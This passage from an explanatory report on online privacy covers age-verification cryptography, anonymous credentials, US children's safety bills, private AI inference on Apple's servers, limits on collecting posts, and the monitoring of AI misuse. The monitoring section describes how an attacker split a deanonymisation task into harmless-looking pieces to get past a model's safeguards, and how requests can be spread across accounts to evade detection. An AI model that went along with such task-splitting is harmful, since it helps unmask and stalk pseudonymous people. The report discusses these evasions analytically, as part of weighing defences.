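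The plain statements protect people less. *Clear Human Web* (2026) explains that the issuer supplies them in batches and the app uses each one once, so two sites cannot tell that they have the same visitor. But the issuer knows which statements it gave Ines, and could identify her if a site shared the one it received. The main identity wallet also relies on batches, and the cryptographer Lehmann argues that this does not meet the unlinkability requirement in EU law.

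This largely explains a dispute between EFF and the age-check industry. EFF warns that issuers could track every use of a credential, while the trade body AVPA replies that a properly designed system prevents this. AVPA is right about what the cryptography can do. EFF's worry is reasonable for the plain statements, although the issuer would need the sites' records to track their use.

In July 2025, Google published its own zero-knowledge software, building on a partnership with the German savings banks (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). Its proof system, Longfellow, works with the kind of signature that existing credentials carry, so governments would not have to replace those credentials. Lueks and colleagues caution that Google's approach is highly complex and that other researchers have yet to verify it. The nonprofit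 ISRG has since written an independent second version, which may help expose mistakes and which its partners plan to use in an EU wallet.

Better cryptography would leave several other problems:

- **Borrowed proofs.** An adult can set up a phone for a child, and a VPN can make a visitor appear to be in a country without age checks. EFF also reports that a researcher's browser extension got the EU system to accept the same over-18 token repeatedly.
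- **Pooled credentials.** Several people may be able to combine their credentials and pass as one person, according to *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026). Tying one person's credentials together would prevent this, but it is hard to do without making that person's visits linkable.
- **Excessive requests.** EDPS's *TechDispatch on Digital Identity Wallets* (2025) warns that some sites will ask for more than they need, and that people can disclose too much when it takes only a tap.
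- **Exclusion.** Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, argue that credentials from central authorities may shut some people out.

Age checks can also reduce anonymity indirectly. Lueks and colleagues expect sites to encourage visitors to create accounts so that they do not have to prove their age on each visit. Someone who used to read a site without logging in would then leave a history there.

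The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, according to Burt (2026) in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*.

### Age-check bills in the United States

About half of US states had age-check laws by August 2026, EFF reports. In June, the House of Representatives voted 267 to 117 to pass a package of children's online safety bills, the KIDS Act. The package left out a duty of care that senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August, a Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Neither bill appears to have become law since.

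By its own terms, the House's version of the Kids Online Safety Act does not require age verification, but it gives sites extra duties whenever they know "or should have known" that a user is under 17. EFF's Joe Mullin argues on Techdirt that sites will check every user's age, including adults', to avoid being sued. The legislative package also limits chatbot features for minors under the same standard.

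That seems a likely response, at least for large sites with a lot to lose. Ines could stay pseudonymous if sites accepted zero-knowledge proofs, but they might choose identity-card uploads because these are easier to set up, which would create many more databases connecting accounts to names.

### Accountability without names

People who favour identity checks reasonably worry that someone banned from a forum for threats can open another account in a minute, and that one person with 500 accounts can pose as many people. If the forum knew its users' names, it could keep the banned person out and tell a victim whom to sue.

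Much of this is possible without names. A wallet can combine a secret in Ines's credential with the forum's address to produce a code that stays the same on that forum but differs on every other site. The forum can then allow one account per code and ban a code without learning whose it is. The EDPS accepts that fraud investigators may need to link one wallet user's transactions, but says they should identify the user only if the investigation requires it.

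Apple already limits abuse in a related way in Private Cloud Compute, its service that runs AI models for iPhones and Macs. The service gives each user's device a blind-signed credential, which the device exchanges for batches of one-time tokens and uses them to make requests. Apple can limit how many tokens a credential can get, or block the credential, without knowing who holds it. However, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that the service accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times, so the limits were looser than Apple described.

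To limit each person to one account, a site would also need someone to certify that every credential belongs to a different person. *Clear Human Web* notes that Privacy Pass, an existing system for anonymous tokens, has no issuer that does this. A banned user may also borrow a friend's credential.

Anonymous credentials help least when a victim needs to find the person who threatened them. A system could keep a sealed record of each name for a court to open, but governments could then demand names from whoever held the key, much as they now subpoena platforms. Credentials can replace identity checks for limiting how many accounts each person can have and for enforcing bans, but lawsuits and prosecutions will still sometimes require a name.

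### AI services that learn less about their users

An AI company can normally see a user's prompts, account and IP address. Running the model on the user's device keeps all three from the company, but phones can run only fairly small models. When Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's AI features, proofreading and rewriting ran on the device, while summarising a text or an email used Apple's servers. The device did not show the user where each task ran and had no setting to keep everything local.

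Even an agent that runs entirely on a phone may reveal private facts about its user. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* that if an agent adds summaries of what it has learned to a shared library of skills, those summaries can include private facts. Websites can also learn about a user from how the agent browses. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied four agents and found that what they knew about their users influenced which pages they opened. For example, if Ines's agent knew that she was pregnant and opened only a hotel's pages on cots and medical help, the hotel could guess that she was pregnant.

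#### Sealed hardware

Larger models have to run on a server. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, which should prevent even the server's operator from reading it. In Apple's system, the server sends the phone a signed measurement of the software it is running. The phone checks that this software appears in a public log, which Apple can add to but not edit, and only then sends the key that unlocks the request. Google and Meta run similar services, although *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) notes that the services vary in their guarantees and in how far outsiders can inspect them.

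The server still has to decrypt a request to answer it, so privacy depends on the software deleting the request afterwards. The check shows which program is running, but not whether it works as intended. Apple publishes the programs for researchers to examine, but Dittmar and colleagues say that it has not released all the source code and that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs to compare them.

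The hardware is another possible weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that trusted execution environments are not secure by design against someone with physical access, so users must also trust whoever guards the building. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend its service to Google's cloud, using hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that this adds independent security checks but also more companies users must trust.

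#### Requests without an account

Apple also separates requests from the people who make them. A relay run by another company receives the user's IP address but cannot read the request, while Apple's server can read the request but does not receive the address. This works as long as the two companies do not share what they know. The blind-signed tokens show that a device is allowed to use the service without identifying its owner.

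Dittmar and colleagues found that the tokens contain an extra value that can reveal which requests came from the same device. The risk is limited because only the server processing a request receives everything needed to link it to others from the same device. But a series of linked requests can reveal a lot about someone, and a single request to summarize an email that begins "Dear Ines" may be enough to identify them.

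Signing out of an ordinary assistant gives much less protection. Kochar and colleagues cite research showing that trackers inside some AI services share prompts, conversation titles and links with outside companies.

Private services also make misuse harder to stop, because a company that cannot read requests cannot see when someone is using its model to investigate strangers. Apple's devices send their credential with each request so that the company could act on abuse, but Apple says it does not yet use the credential for this purpose. The server also failed to check the credential's signature, so an abuser might be able to get around a future block.

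### Limits on collecting posts

To search a whole forum for one person, an attacker first has to collect everyone's posts. If a site let each account open 1,000 profiles a day, an attacker with one account would need 89 days to collect the 89,000 Hacker News profiles in the LinkedIn experiment. An attacker with 89 accounts could collect them in one day.

Written rules can restrain people who respect them. IMDb's terms limited the researchers who studied Netflix data to a few dozen IMDb users, but a criminal might have ignored those terms.

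Some platforms, including Reddit, let users hide the list of posts on their profile. The posts remain visible in the original discussions, so an attacker has to find them one by one. Hiding the list probably helps because matching is harder with fewer posts, but none of the matching experiments tested hidden histories. A platform can also weaken its own limits, as Meta did by letting Muse search Facebook and Instagram.

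Restricting people-search services would make it harder to find someone's address or relatives from a name or phone number. California's Delete Act, for example, requires registered data brokers to act on deletion requests that residents make through a single state website. The law cannot remove data from leaked databases, which the dossier agent could also search.

All these limits add more to the cost of searching for many people than to the cost of searching for one. If new limits raised the price of an agent's search from $4 to $8, a stalker looking for one person would pay $4 more, while someone trying to identify 10,000 people would pay $40,000 more. New limits also can't protect posts that somebody has already copied.

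### Monitoring and testing AI models

An AI assistant judges a request mostly by the current conversation, but the company that runs it can look for patterns across an account. For example, 500 requests to identify the owners of pseudonymous accounts would be suspicious, even though a single request to find a person is ordinary. OpenAI has caught some misuse, including by the Chinese monitoring accounts it banned.

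Attackers can make the pattern harder to see by spreading requests over several accounts or splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. Li split the work to get past a model's safeguards when identifying the scientists Anthropic had interviewed. Lermen and colleagues did not need to split theirs. They counted their agent's refusals together with cases where it found nobody, so their result does not show how many scientists the refusals protected.

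A company can test a new model before release to learn whether stronger safeguards are needed, although testing alone does not prevent misuse. It could give the model writing samples from volunteers whose identities the company knows, then measure how many volunteers the model names, how often it is right and how much each search costs. Such a test would probably be informative, since the models that Desai and colleagues tested differed widely in how many reviewers they could name.

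Monitoring and refusals don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Radway and colleagues used two such models to infer private facts from people's phones. The developer can't take back downloaded copies or see how people use them. Testing these models before release is therefore especially valuable, while the developer can still withhold them.

The table below summarises which attackers each protection hinders:

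| Protection | Hinders | Does not hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Tor | Sites and officials tracing an IP address; internet providers recording visits | Anyone reading the posts; someone who can watch both a suspect's connection and the site |
| Plain one-time age statement | Sites trying to recognise a visitor | An issuer and a site that share records |
| Zero-knowledge age proof | Sites, issuers and data thieves looking for a name | Anyone reading the posts; a site that already has the user's email address or card details |
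| AI model on the user's device | The AI company and anyone demanding its records | Websites observing what an agent does; anyone who gets into the device |
| Sealed hardware, with a relay and tokens | Company staff and most intruders | Someone who can tamper with the hardware; faulty software; names in the prompt, if the server keeps it |
| Limits on collection and hidden histories | Someone searching thousands of accounts | Someone investigating one person; anyone with an old copy |
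| Restricted people-search | Casual searchers | Users of leaked databases |
| Monitoring and refusals | Users of that company's own service | Users of open-weight models |
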